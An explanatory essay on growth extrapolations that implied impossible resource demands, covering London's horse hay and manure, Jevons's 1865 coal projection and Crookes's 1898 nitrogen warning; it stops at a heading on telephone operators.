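# Growth forecasts that implied impossible demands for labour, energy or materials, and what became of them

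## How steady growth becomes an impossible requirement

Anything that keeps growing by a constant percentage each year will eventually need more of some resource than exists. At 3.5% a year, a quantity doubles in just over 20 years and is 31 times as large after a century. Since the nineteenth century, forecasters have extended growth rates like this into the future and projected requirements that nobody could meet: more coal than Britain could cheaply mine, more telephone operators than there were young women to hire, more scientists than people. In recent years they have done the same for the computing power, electricity and text used in artificial intelligence. Most of the dates in the older forecasts have passed, and what happened instead is the best evidence for judging the newer ones.

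Extrapolation means carrying a past growth rate forward unchanged. Mark Twain mocked it in *Life on the Mississippi*, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Mark Twain on Extrapolation* (2018). The lower Mississippi occasionally gets shorter when it cuts through the neck of a horseshoe bend. Twain projected this shortening until the results were absurd, and marvelled at the "wholesale returns of conjecture" to be had from "such a trifling investment of fact". His river lost about the same length in each period, whereas growth by a fixed percentage produces absurd results sooner because each year's increase is larger than the last.

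### From a growth rate to a date

The doubling time of a quantity growing at a constant rate is roughly 70 divided by its annual percentage growth rate. A quantity growing at 3.5% a year therefore doubles in about 20 years.

The quantity in question is usually a product. Activity is how much of a thing people do, such as calls connected or computations run. Intensity is how much of a resource each unit of activity takes. Together they give the requirement:

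requirement = activity × intensity

London's horses make a convenient example because historians have estimated both their number and their diet. Peter Atkins, in *The 'Charmed Circle'*, estimates that there were about 200,000 in 1893. He assumes each needed at least 10 pounds of hay a day, which comes to 325,000 tons a year for the city. The activity here is keeping horses, the intensity is 10 pounds of hay a day per horse, and the requirement is the 325,000 tons.

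The ceiling is the most of a resource that anyone could supply. The crossing date is the date at which the extrapolated requirement passes the ceiling. To find it, count how many doublings separate present use from the ceiling, and multiply by the time each one takes. The count of doublings is the base-2 logarithm, log2, of the ratio between the two (a ceiling eight times present use is three doublings away, so log2 of 8 is 3):

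years to the crossing date = doubling time × log2(ceiling ÷ present use)

Suppose someone in 1893 had forecast when London's horses would need more hay than Middlesex and Surrey could grow. The forecast is invented, but the figures are real. Atkins reports that the two counties had 160,000 acres of meadow in the 1890s, and that the most intensive farms produced six tons an acre. If every acre had yielded that much, the counties could have grown 960,000 tons, a little under three times the requirement. Atkins also reports 30,000 horses in London in 1800, so their number had doubled about every 34 years. At that rate, demand would have reached the limit after 1.56 doublings, or 53 years, in 1946.

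Large errors in the ceiling change the date when growth reaches it less than one might expect. A tenfold error in either the ceiling or the estimate of present use from which the extrapolation begins moves that date by log2 of 10, or 3.3 doubling times. At 3.5% a year, the rate for British coal in the 1860s, that is about 67 years, so the amount of coal in the ground still matters a good deal. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, the figure OpenAI published for the largest AI training runs of the 2010s, it is only about 11 months.

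An error in the growth rate can do more harm, because the doubling time multiplies everything else. Mitsuda (2018), in *Incapacitated Horses, Traffic Policing and Spectator Morals in Late Victorian London*, cites an estimate of 11,000 horses in London at the start of the nineteenth century, compared with Atkins's 30,000. With the lower figure, the hay forecast's doubling time drops from 34 years to 22 and the crossing date moves from 1946 to 1928, even though the ceiling and present use are unchanged.

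The intensity may also change. Atkins reports that the London General Omnibus Company, the city's main bus operator, fed each horse 10.9 pounds of hay a day in 1857 and 6.75 pounds in 1876. Cheap imported maize had begun to replace hay and oats. According to Atkins, this helped the number of horses rise while demand for Middlesex hay held steady or fell. A forecaster who multiplied a growing number of horses by a fixed ration would have been getting hay demand wrong for decades before 1946.

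### "If this continues"

"If horse numbers and rations go on as they are, the two counties will run short of hay in 1946" is a conditional statement. It is true as long as the inputs and the arithmetic are right, and nothing that happened in 1946 could refute it, because the condition had long since stopped holding. Someone who leaves out the "if" and predicts that the hay will run out in 1946 is also claiming that nothing will interrupt the growth for 53 years. That claim is about inventors, prices and habits, and the arithmetic is not evidence for it.

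The conditional is still useful, because growth that leads to something impossible will not continue. If the inputs are sound, the growth has to slow by the crossing date at the latest. The conditional does not show what will slow it or how painful the slowdown will be.

*The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), an essay by the historian Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, attacks reports of the type "If trend X continues, the result will be disaster". Davies objects that their writers falsely assume things will go on as they are. That is a fair objection to a prediction, but not to a conditional statement, whose author has stated the assumption openly. Davies is more convincing when he argues that these writers state the "if" once and then prescribe remedies as though the trend were certain to continue.

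### How such a forecast can end

Either something must change before the crossing date, or the forecaster had the numbers wrong. There are six main possibilities, and each shows up differently in the data.

| Ending | What happens | How it shows in data |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | People meet the same need with a different input or method | Use of the old input falls while the service keeps growing; the new input rises from almost nothing |
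| Saturation | Growth slows because the need is largely met or its causes fade | Activity per person levels off, with no rise in price and no rival method |
| Price response | Users buy less, or suppliers produce more, because the price has risen | The price climbs first; then use drops or supply expands |
| Efficiency gain | Intensity falls with the method otherwise unchanged | Activity keeps growing, and the requirement grows more slowly |
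| Wrong starting figure | The estimate of present use was wrong from the outset | The trend does not bend; a better count puts the whole series at a different level |
| A limit that holds | Supply cannot grow and nobody finds a way round | Use flattens near the ceiling, with high prices, queues or rationing |

London's omnibuses are an unusually clear example of substitution. *The Displacement of London's Horse Omnibus* (Commercial Motor, 1907) gives licence counts that the trade paper obtained from the police. Horse omnibuses fell by 520, from 3,484 at the end of 1905 to 2,964 a year later, while motor omnibuses rose by 565. The paper estimated that, at 11 horses to a vehicle, some 5,000 horses had left the streets in a year. The public did not travel less, and a ministerial answer in Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Omnibus Passengers*, put the total carried at about 377 million in 1910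 and 400 million in 1911. The London General withdrew its last horse buses in October 1911, according to London Transport Museum's *London's horse bus era 1829-1910*, and the last horse service of any operator ran on 4 August 1914.

Trams and trains also helped displace London's horse buses. Commercial Motor blamed electric trams for the withdrawals around Kingston, and mainly a new underground line and cheaper rail fares for those in Holloway. London's first electric tram line opened only in 1901, yet by 1914 trams carried 800 million passengers a year, according to London Transport Museum's *On the Surface 1900-1945*. The order of events was similar in American cities. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) dates the first New York traffic counts with more cars than horses to 1912, but adds that horses were replaced one job at a time, ending with freight in the 1920s. Historians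 interviewed by Nautilus reject the claim that the private car rescued the city. Electric streetcars dominated urban transport for decades between the horse and the car, and cleaning the streets required sanitation laws and public works.

The effect of price is harder to establish. Davies gives it most of the credit, arguing that people looked for alternatives because horses cost more and more to feed and stable. He offers no price series, however, and Atkins finds that the cost of keeping a horse fell between the 1850s and the 1870s. Davies's argument is more plausible for the 1890s. In *The Horse World of London* (1893), the journalist W. J. Gordon wrote that cab horses were getting more expensive. Their manure had once brought in threepence a horse each week, but many owners now had to pay to have it taken away. More expensive horses make motor buses relatively cheaper, so the switch to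 buses may itself have been a response to price. Vehicle counts alone would show only the switch.

New methods do not always displace old ones. Mitsuda notes that people confidently expected the railways to make horses surplus. Instead, the number of horses rose because, as Morris explains, nearly everything sent by rail needed a horse and cart at both ends of the journey.

A forecast can also fail because people believed it. A credible warning of shortage gives investors a reason to dig or build, engineers a reason to look for another method, and officials a reason to ration. If they succeed, the warning looks foolish. This makes forecasts hard to judge, and it tempts their defenders to claim that every warning prevented a shortage. It helps to check whether the people who made the change cited the warning, and whether the change began before the warning.

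There were many warnings about city horses. According to American Heritage's *Urban Pollution-Many Long Years Ago*, health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated in 1900 that a year's manure from the city's 15,000 horses would cover an acre to a height of 175 feet and breed sixteen billion flies. In 1908 the magazine writer Harold Bolce estimated that not banning horses cost New York about 100 million dollars. But streetcar companies had been switching to electricity since the late 1880s, partly because it was cheaper, and no city ever banned horses outright. The warnings may have sped up the move away from horses, but they more plausibly contributed to the street cleaning of the 1890s, when George Waring reorganised New York's sweepers and other cities copied him.

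### Nine feet of manure

Davies's essay is famous for another claim, that a writer in *The Times* of London estimated in 1894 that every street in the city would be under nine feet of manure within 50 years. Davies did not name the writer or give the article's exact date. He also described an international planning conference in New York in 1898 that broke up after three days instead of ten because no delegate could see an answer to the horse problem.

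The story spread quickly and changed as it went. Three years later Morris attributed the estimate to *The Times*, moved the date to 1950, and added a New York forecast of droppings up to Manhattan's third-storey windows by 1930. He gave no footnote for either. *Crisis of 1894* (2020), on the personal website The Attic of Gallimaufry, searched for the story's origin and found no mention of any such panic before Davies's essay. Nobody has produced the article or minutes of the conference, although a planning meeting of about that date does seem to have happened. *The Times* disowned the quotation in 2018. The design podcast 99% Invisible had also repeated the story, in *The Big Crapple*, and later added a note withdrawing the crisis and the conference as unsubstantiated.

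The article may still turn up, but so far the evidence supports only a large and worsening nuisance. Atkins estimates that London's horses produced over two million tons of manure a year in the 1890s, while the farmers within carting distance probably wanted less of it than before. His total is uncertain. It works out at about 65 pounds per horse per day, three times the 22 pounds that American sanitary experts used, perhaps because stable dung came mixed with straw. The closest documented parallel to the nine feet is Rochester's pile, but officials there were describing one year's output and assumed no growth. Both images also leave out the removal of manure. In 1862 boats carried 120,000 tons of it on the Lea Navigation, a waterway in east London, where it made up over a third of all traffic.

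The forecasts that people did publish at the time tended to predict that horse numbers would fall. *London's 110,000 Horses*, published in Commercial Motor in 1910, predicted that only about 26,000 would remain in the County of London by the end of 1915. That looks too low, given that horses still made most of London's deliveries in 1914. In 1907, the magazine had underestimated the decline, predicting that horse buses would survive on the quieter routes.

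Nobody can find the forecast behind the manure story, so the story can't show whether alarming extrapolations come true, though people usually tell it to show that they don't. William Stanley Jevons published his projection for British coal in 1865, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

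## British coal: Jevons's projection of 1865

Jevons reported in *The Coal Question* that British mines raised 80 million tons of coal in 1860, about three-fifths of the output of all the main producing countries. Coal powered the country's mills, railways and steamships and smelted its iron. In 1864 Jevons was an obscure tutor at Owens College in Manchester, and he spent that summer working out how long this could last. He picked the subject partly to get noticed. He told his brother in a letter that his work on logic had "made no noise", so he had better write on something popular for the time being (quoted in Missemer, 2012, *William Stanley Jevons' The Coal Question (1865), beyond the rebound effect*). The book came out in April 1865, and a revised edition followed a year later.

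### A thousand years of coal, or 104

Jevons relied on an estimate by Edward Hull of the Geological Survey that Britain had 83,544 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. British mines raised 83.6 million tons in 1861, so at that rate the coal would last about 1,000 years. Hussey Vivian, a coal owner and MP, had told the Commons that South Wales alone could supply England for 500 years. Jevons thought such figures irrelevant because they assumed that coal use would stay constant, when it had roughly doubled in twenty years.

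Others had tried to allow for growth. Hull calculated that the coal would last 172 years if use kept doubling every twenty years. The correct figure is about 106, but Hull did not believe the premise and guessed that output would level off at no more than 100 million tons a year. Sir William Armstrong, a Newcastle industrialist, assumed in 1863 that output would keep rising by 2.75 million tons a year, and got 212 years. Jevons objected to assuming equal yearly increases. He argued that population grows by a constant percentage if each generation raises families as large as its parents did, and that industry grows the same way because each invention helps bring about the next.

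Jevons needed a growth rate to project a century ahead, but reliable figures covered only the ten years from 1854, when the Mining Record Office began collecting returns, to 1863. Growth over that period averaged 3.26% a year. Jevons preferred to compare two boom years, 1854 and 1861, which gave 3.7%, and he settled on 3.5%. Projecting that rate backwards gave him 10.2 million tons for 1801, close to Hull's guess of 10 million, but 19 million for 1819, well above a published estimate of 13 million. He had some reason to ignore the published estimates, since those from the early 1850s ranged from 34 million to 57 million tons and the first proper count found 64.7 million.

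His table gives a figure for every tenth year. The version here takes every second entry and adds a running total.

| Year | Coal used in the year (million tons) | Share of Hull's total used up since the start of 1861 |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 83.6 | 0.1% |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 3% |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 9% |
| 1921 | 658.6 | 20% |
| 1941 | 1,310.5 | 44% |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | 89% |

A coalfield is a fixed stock, so the crossing date here is when cumulative use reaches Hull's figure, which happens in 1965, after 104 years. Jevons thought that 50% more coal might delay the climax of British growth by a generation, but with use growing 3.5% a year, the extra coal would have lasted only about 12 years.

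### What Jevons expected to stop the growth

Jevons offered his table, which reached 2,607 million tons of coal a year, as proof that growth of 3.5% a year had to end. He wrote that "we can never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed", and that the check must become perceptible within a century. Some early readers missed this, and in the second edition he complained that a newspaper correspondent had him forecasting 576 million people in Britain by 1961. He also mentioned in passing a "moderate supposition" that something might check the growth within half a century, when consumption would probably be three or four times its level when he wrote. Steady growth at 3.5% would have made it five and a half times that level over the same half-century.

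Jevons called the coal mines "literally inexhaustible". He expected coal to remain in the ground but to cost more and more to extract, and wrote in his opening chapter that exhaustion would show itself as a rise in price. Missemer describes this as an economic definition of exhaustion, as opposed to a physical one.

Jevons expected coal to become more expensive as mines went deeper, though he thought heat alone would not stop the miners. Hull had estimated a temperature of 120°F at 4,000 feet by adding the warming of the air to the warming of the rock, but Jevons corrected this to 106°F, which men could bear. Deep mines were expensive to sink and run. At Monkwearmouth, near Sunderland, water poured into the new shaft at 3,000 gallons a minute, and the owners waited twenty years from the first digging to reach the seam that made the pit a success. At South Hetton colliery, only 140 of the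 529 workers cut coal, while the others moved it, sorted it, or kept the mine running. Jevons reckoned that once British coal came from an average depth of about 2,000 feet, manufacturers would be paying about double for fuel.

Jevons expected coal to become more expensive for British manufacturers but not for their American rivals. Around Pittsburgh the seams lay open in the river banks, and coal cost 2 to 4 shillings a ton at the pit, compared with 6 to 10 in England. American coalfields covered 37 times the area of Britain's. Jevons concluded that Britain would lose its manufacturing lead while it still had plenty of coal.

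### Wind, wood and petroleum

Jevons devoted a chapter to possible substitutes for coal. He wanted a source of power that was plentiful, cheap and available on demand, and he found that each alternative failed at least one of these tests. Most of his reasoning was sound for the machines of 1865. An ordinary windmill had the power of seven horses at most, so the Dowlais ironworks would have needed 1,000 of them and would have stood idle in calm weather. Factories that used water power had to be built beside a river. Replacing coal with firewood would have required forests two and a half times the size of the United Kingdom. Jevons also pointed out that electricity, of which many people had high hopes, only carries power from place to place, and something still has to turn the generator.

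Jevons was badly wrong about petroleum. He granted that it was better than coal for many purposes, but he thought the supply small and uncertain, and it was expensive at £15 a ton. He also believed it came from coal, so using more of it would drain the mines faster. Importing as much coal as Britain then used would take about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and he called the idea "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". Britain has imported more coal than it mines since 2001, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019).

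Another of Jevons's arguments has held up better. He argued that if somebody discovered a new source of power, perhaps by collecting sunbeams, Britain had no reason to expect an unusually large share of it. He cared about Britain's advantage over other countries, and a substitute available to everyone would end that advantage as surely as expensive coal would.

### Better engines, more coal

Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase coal use, "the very contrary" of what many of his contemporaries expected. He treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the tons each one burned, a version of activity times intensity. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and draw in new capital, the price of iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved.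 Cheap iron also encourages other industries, which burn coal too.

Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. The coal needed to make a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds. Total coal use then rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. The steam engine had a similar history. Thomas Savery's early engine was so wasteful that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". By 1859 a good engine did about ten times as much work per bushel of coal as the engines of 1769, and steam power had spread through the whole economy.

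Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. It is the extreme case of the rebound effect, the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. Madureira (2012), in *The Anxiety of Abundance*, points out that the paradox needs a rebound of more than 100%, and that Jevons treated this as the only possible outcome. If the coal needed per unit of output halves, output has to more than double for total coal use to rise. That can happen when a technology is young and its cost limits its use, as with Savery's engine. Jevons's examples do not show that it always happens, and he did not try to estimate how much Scottish iron-making would have grown without the better furnaces.

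### What the mines produced

British output peaked in 1913 at 292 million tonnes, according to Our World in Data, or 287 million of the slightly heavier tons Jevons used. His growth rate gives 500 million tons for that year, so actual output was 43% lower. Output had grown by an average of about 2.4% a year since 1861 and had only just reached the level his growth rate gives for 1897.

Armstrong's assumption of equal yearly increases would have given about 229 million tons in 1913, which is too low but much closer to actual output than Jevons's projection. Madureira also finds that the simpler method did better. Hull's maximum of 100 million tons was too low by a factor of almost three. The best of these forecasts was Jevons's own passing remark about a check to growth within half a century. Output peaked 48 years after his book, at about three times the 1865 level.

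Output fell by around 2% a year from 1913 until the late 1940s, according to *Jevons' coal question* (2011), an article on the energy and environment website Resilience. It recovered briefly after the government nationalised the mines in 1947. The UK government (2013) puts deep-mined output at 217 million tonnes in 1954, about a tenth of what Jevons's curve gives for that year, and at 102 million in 1983. The last deep mine closed in 2015. Total UK output had fallen to 120,000 tonnes by 2025, according to the government's annual energy statistics, *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026).

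### Why output fell short

The gap that had opened by 1913 arose mainly because demand for energy had grown more slowly than Jevons assumed. Oil and gas explain very little of it, since coal supplied more than 95% of Britain's energy in 1900 and still about 90% in 1950, according to Our World in Data.

Jevons's book impressed William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, and helped bring about a Royal Commission on coal, which sat from 1866 to 1871. The engineer Richard Price-Williams advised the commission that the rapid growth was a temporary result of the arrival of steam power and could not continue. Resilience dates the slowdown to the 1880s. Coal prices were tending downwards in that decade, Madureira notes, so high prices are unlikely to have caused it. The slowdown looks more like saturation, as the burst of growth that came with steam faded. More efficient use of coal probably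 contributed too, though the large efficiency gains came later.

The commission estimated that Britain's coal would last 360 years. It assumed slower growth in population and coal use, and it added 56.2 billion tons of undiscovered coal to the 90.2 billion in known fields. It was hardly neutral, since its members included Vivian and other open opponents of Jevons's thesis. It was also unlucky, because coal prices rose sharply in the year it reported and the Commons soon appointed another committee to find out why. But it was right to disagree with Jevons about the growth rate, which mattered most.

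Mining costs and foreign competition matter more for the decline after 1913, and Jevons's argument looks much stronger on these points. Between 1865 and 1913 the number of coal workers rose from 315,000 to 1.13 million, while output per hour fell from about 0.14 tons to 0.11, according to Resilience. Miners were following deeper and thinner seams, as he had predicted. British owners were also slow to adopt machinery, which cut just 8.5% of the coal in 1913. German mines overtook British ones in output per hour after 1910 and were 23.6% ahead by 1935. After the First World War, Germany also had to send free coal to France and Italy as reparations, which took customers from British exporters. In the last quarter of 1925, British mines raised 73% of their coal at a loss.

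The Jevons paradox no longer held for British coal between the wars. The economist H. W. Singer, quoted by Resilience, calculated in 1941 that more economical use between 1924 and 1935 had cut industrial coal consumption by 28% from what it would otherwise have been. This comparison can miss a rebound, because cheaper power may itself have raised industrial output. But the economy grew between the wars while its total coal use did not, so any rebound offset well under 100% of the savings. Oil, which the navy had adopted, also helped hold coal use down.

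Oil and then gas were the main fuels that later replaced coal. Our World in Data reports that coal's share of British energy fell to about half by 1970 and to under 3% by 2023. Britain's last coal power station closed in September 2024. Most of the coal is still in the ground. In 1913, a geological congress estimated Britain's coal at the equivalent of 161.5 billion tonnes, a generous figure that included coal that might not be possible to mine. Madureira estimates that the country mined less than 9% of that amount between 1914 and 2008.

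### Cheap coal and the British lead

Madureira blames the overshoot on Jevons's belief that nothing could replace coal, and says he neglected how higher prices slow depletion. The criticism about substitutes is fair, although it applies mainly to the decades after 1913. The criticism about prices is harder to accept, because Jevons expected rising prices to end the growth. Resilience quotes him explaining that higher prices would make more seams worth working, but that this would help little because the high price was the harm.

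Growth in British coal slowed decades before the peak, without the price rise Jevons had predicted, and a world war helped determine when the peak came. The judgement in Resilience that events unfolded more or less as he expected, at least for coal, is therefore too generous about his timing. His warning cannot be credited with averting a shortage either, because he rejected taxes and limits on coal use and proposed only paying off the national debt while the country was still rich.

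Jevons was largely right that Britain could not keep both cheap coal and the industrial lead that depended on it. He expected the loss to bring either poverty or a yearly exodus of young people. Britain lost its place as an industrial centre but stayed generally prosperous, at first by using coal more efficiently and later by burning oil and gas.

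## Nitrogen for wheat: Crookes's warning of 1898

In September 1898 the chemist Sir William Crookes spoke in Bristol as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, he warned that the countries that lived on bread would run short of wheat in about thirty years. He compared this with Jevons's warning about coal, calling the exhaustion of the world's fixed nitrogen, the form that crops can use, "a matter of far greater importance". The Spectator made the same comparison less kindly that week, writing that the address recalled Jevons's "sensational predictions". Unlike Jevons, who had found nothing that could replace coal, Crookes proposed a new source of nitrogen in the same speech.

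### Bread-eaters and acres

Crookes used "bread-eaters" to mean the peoples of Europe and the white populations of North America, Australasia and other areas of European settlement. He put their number at 371 million in 1871 and 516.5 million in 1898, growth of about 1.2% a year. Each needed 4.5 bushels of wheat a year, including grain for seed. Together they needed 2,324 million bushels, but the last harvest had supplied only 1,921 million. Stocks from earlier years had covered most of the gap, but Crookes believed they were now almost gone.

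He then looked for more land in each wheat-growing country. He found practically no unploughed prairie left in the United States that would suit wheat. He ruled out most of Siberia because its summers were too short and cool, and he put Argentina's limit at 30 million acres. In all, he thought farmers could add about 100 million acres to the 163 million that already fed the bread-eaters. He assumed the new land would yield the current average of 12.7 bushels an acre.

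| | Million bushels a year |
|---|---|
| Average crop from the existing 163 million acres | 2,070 |
| Crop from 100 million more acres | 1,270 |
| Ceiling | 3,340 |
| Requirement of about 746 million bread-eaters in 1931 | 3,357 |

The shortage forecast for 1931 was therefore only 17 million bushels, a figure Crookes (1917) gives in a footnote in *The Wheat Problem*, the book that grew out of the address. This was half of one per cent of the requirement, or about six months' growth in demand. Demand would first exceed supply in 1931, and the serious shortage would come afterwards, when the bread-eaters would need another 330 million bushels within ten years and have no land left to grow them on.

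Crookes's wheat requirement rises by only about 1.1% a year between 1898 and 1931, a rate at which it doubles in roughly 62 years. With growth this slow, the date when the requirement passes the largest possible harvest depends heavily on the size of that harvest. If farmers had harvested 20 bushels an acre from the same 263 million acres, the requirement would not have passed the harvest until about 1971.

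### Twelve million tons of nitrate

To reach the twenty bushels Crookes wanted, wheat would need more nitrogen, which plants use to build proteins. The air above every square yard of ground contains about seven tons of nitrogen, but its atoms are tightly bound in pairs that plants cannot split. The nitrogen first has to be fixed, meaning combined with another element, such as hydrogen in ammonia or oxygen in nitrate. Lightning fixes a little, and so do bacteria that live on the roots of clover and beans.

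Ekstrand (1920) explained in *Award ceremony speech*, delivered when Fritz Haber received his Nobel Prize, that soil normally stays fertile if the waste from its crops goes back into it, but that much larger harvests need added fertiliser. British towns were not returning this waste to the soil, and Crookes valued the fixed nitrogen they flushed out to sea at £16 million a year.

Crookes thought sodium nitrate, which miners dug from a rainless plain in northern Chile, was the only source big enough for the world's wheat. He estimated how much nitrate the wheat would need from trials by John Lawes and Henry Gilbert at Rothamsted, an English experimental farm. One field there had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure. Over the next thirteen years, with 560 pounds of nitrate an acre and some other minerals, it averaged 36.4. Each extra bushel had taken nearly 23 pounds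 of nitrate. Raising the yield by 7.3 bushels on 163 million acres would therefore take about 12 million tons a year, on top of the 1.25 million the world already used. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because crops respond less and less to each further dose, and Crookes applied the average result of a heavy dressing to a light one.

Cautious people in Chile estimated that the good ore would last 20 to 30 years at a little over a million tons a year. Crookes allowed as many years again for poorer ore, which hardly anyone thought worth mining, for a total of perhaps 50 years. At 12 million tons a year, the same deposits would last about four years.

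### The critics and the glut of 1931

Popular Science Monthly published a reply by Edward Atkinson of Boston that December. He argued that the United States alone had 64 million acres of practically unused land fit for wheat, and that farmers would plant it if buyers guaranteed them a dollar a bushel in London. At 15 bushels an acre, that land would yield 960 million bushels, three-quarters of what Crookes expected from all the new wheat land in the world. Crookes had granted that higher wheat prices would lead to better farming, at least in Britain, but like Jevons he considered the high price itself the calamity.

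Atkinson also complained that Crookes thought only about wheat. Crookes had dismissed other grains as inferior food for muscles and brains, and had warned that without fixed nitrogen "the great Caucasian race" would lose its place in the world. Atkinson answered with a table of nutrients. Maize meal supplied 1,650 calories a pound and wheat flour 1,660, while oatmeal had more calories and more protein than either, so a shortage of wheat alone need not have meant hunger. He added that Crookes had discussed only clover as a way of restoring nitrogen to the soil, although farmers in the American South were already doing it cheaply with cowpeas, soya beans and alfalfa.

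Lawes and Gilbert, whose trials had produced the nitrate figures, did not share the alarm either. They published an article, *The world's wheat supply*, in *The Times* in December 1898.

Crookes replied in 1899 that he had meant a warning, not a prophecy, and invited his critics to stone him if he proved wrong. By the 1917 edition he admitted they had been right on some points, but he still rejected Atkinson's claims about American land. Thirty-seven counties in western Kansas had lost 45% of their people between 1888 and 1898 because wheat there failed one year in three. This is good evidence that much of the empty land could not grow wheat reliably.

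The same chapter contains evidence against Crookes. Russian immigrants were growing wheat more successfully in those dry districts with their own methods and varieties. A then-recent estimate was that Canada might eventually produce 1,000 million bushels a year. Crookes had expected Canada to have no more than 12 million acres of wheat by the early 1920s, which would produce about 150 million bushels at the average yield. He had based this limit on the land that suited the wheat and machinery of the 1890s, and both were changing.

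In the year of the predicted shortage, the world had more wheat than it could sell. *The World Wheat Situation, 1930-31* (1931), a review by the Food Research Institute at Stanford University, reported record stocks, and prices lower in most countries than in any year since 1894. The Depression had lowered prices in general, but wheat had become unusually cheap even compared with other goods. Outside Russia, wheat production had grown by about 2% a year since 1922, while population had grown by about 1%.

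Most of the extra wheat came from extra land. New machinery had made it cheaper to farm dry country, and several governments were encouraging farmers to grow wheat. The average yield outside Russia was about 15 bushels an acre, well below the 20 that Crookes had thought necessary. His forecast for 1931 therefore failed mainly because he had underestimated how much land could be used for wheat, not because chemists averted the shortage.

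Joseph Davis, a director of the Stanford institute, re-examined Crookes's argument in 1932. According to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), he concluded that the main obstacles to higher living standards were "political and social factors, not natural or economic limitations". That was a natural conclusion to draw during a glut. The world's population has roughly quadrupled since then, and feeding it has taken far more fixed nitrogen than Crookes asked for.

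### From electric arcs to ammonia

Crookes proposed making nitrate from the nitrogen in the air. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric current makes nitrogen and oxygen combine, giving acids that chemists can turn into nitrate. Lord Rayleigh had since repeated this on a larger scale, and Crookes calculated from Rayleigh's results that a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. With cheap hydroelectric power from Niagara, he thought nitrate would cost £5 a ton at most, compared with £7 10s. for nitrate from Chile.

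Crookes asked whether he was "simply shifting difficulties a little further back", and answered that Niagara alone could provide the power for 12 million tons of nitrate a year. This was wrong by his own figures. That much nitrate would take 168 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant supply of about 19 gigawatts (a gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor). The Niagara River would give less than 6 GW, even if its full drop from Lake Erie to Lake Ontario were used.

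Engineers did build arc furnaces like this in Norway, where water power was cheap. But another method soon overtook them. Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. Bosch (1932) recalled in his Nobel lecture that Haber brought the idea to the chemical company BASF in 1908. Haber had a working laboratory apparatus in 1909, and Carl Bosch led the team that turned it into an industrial process. The reaction is:

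N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The arrows point both ways because ammonia also breaks up again into the two gases. The Haber–Bosch process works as follows:

1. **Hydrogen and nitrogen.** The nitrogen comes from air. BASF got its hydrogen from water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide made by passing steam over hot coke. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*, the company cooled the mixture to −205°C, which liquefied everything except the hydrogen.
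2. **Pressure.** Four volumes of gas turn into two volumes of ammonia, so squeezing the mixture favours ammonia, as the *Award ceremony speech* for Bosch's Nobel Prize explained. Haber's apparatus ran at 150 to 350 times atmospheric pressure.
3. **Heat.** Cold gases react too slowly to be of use. The reaction gives off heat, however, and if the gases are too hot, more of the ammonia breaks up.
4. **A catalyst.** This is a substance that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Nitrogen molecules settle on an iron surface, where their atoms can come apart and join with hydrogen. KIT's *200 Years of Pioneering Spirit* gives 600 to 900°C for Haber's early experiments and 400 to 500°C for Bosch's process with iron.
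5. **Cooling.** The ammonia turns to liquid and drains off. The gases that have not reacted go round again.

Haber's catalysts were impractical for a factory because the world had only a few kilograms of osmium, and uranium was expensive and spoiled easily. According to The Chemical Engineer, Bosch's assistant Alwin Mittasch needed about 20,000 experiments to perfect a catalyst based on iron oxide. The reactors often exploded until Bosch designed a double-walled tube in 1911. The first plant, at Oppau on the Rhine, started up on 9 September 1913, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*.

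A year later Oppau was making 40 tons of ammonia a day, according to the German patent office, DPMA. At that rate, a year's output would contain 0.6% of the nitrogen in Crookes's 12 million tons of nitrate. The First World War then cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and the country needed fixed nitrogen for explosives as well as crops. Crookes cited estimates that German output had reached about 300,000 tons of ammonia a year and would probably reach 500,000 in 1917. The war did more to speed this expansion than Crookes's warning, though the warning may have drawn chemists to the problem.

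### Seventy times the requirement

The world now makes about 180 million tons of ammonia a year, according to heise online. Ammonia is 82% nitrogen by weight and sodium nitrate 16%, so that output contains over 70 times as much nitrogen as the 12 million tons of nitrate that had looked impossible. Even on Crookes's generous estimate, the Chilean deposits held about as much nitrogen as three weeks of present ammonia output. BASF (2013) reported that its two plants at the original site were making more than 2,000 tons of ammonia a day, enough to meet about 30% of Crookes's requirement.

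Most of the world's ammonia becomes fertiliser. The Chemical Engineer estimates that food production would be about a third lower without the Haber-Bosch process, which implies that the process feeds about a third of humanity. Other widely quoted estimates put the share nearer half. Unlike demand for British coal, which fell short of Jevons's projection, demand for nitrogen far exceeded Crookes's, and a new source of supply kept up with it.

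Crookes noted in 1917 that Haber's process had the advantage of not depending on cheap electricity. But it needs hydrogen, which most plants now make from natural gas. Not counting fuel burned for heat and pressure, the chemical reactions produce nearly a ton of carbon dioxide for every ton of ammonia, or nearly two tons if the hydrogen is made from coal.

Crops also fail to take up much of the nitrogen that farmers spread. Crookes described an experiment in which a manured plot lay fallow. In September its soil held 170 pounds of nitrogen per acre as nitrate, and by February only 50 pounds remained. Nitrate that washes out of fields feeds algae in rivers and coastal waters, and when the algae rot they use up the oxygen that fish need. Soil microbes convert some of the remaining nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas.

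## Telephone operators: a forecast shortage of young women

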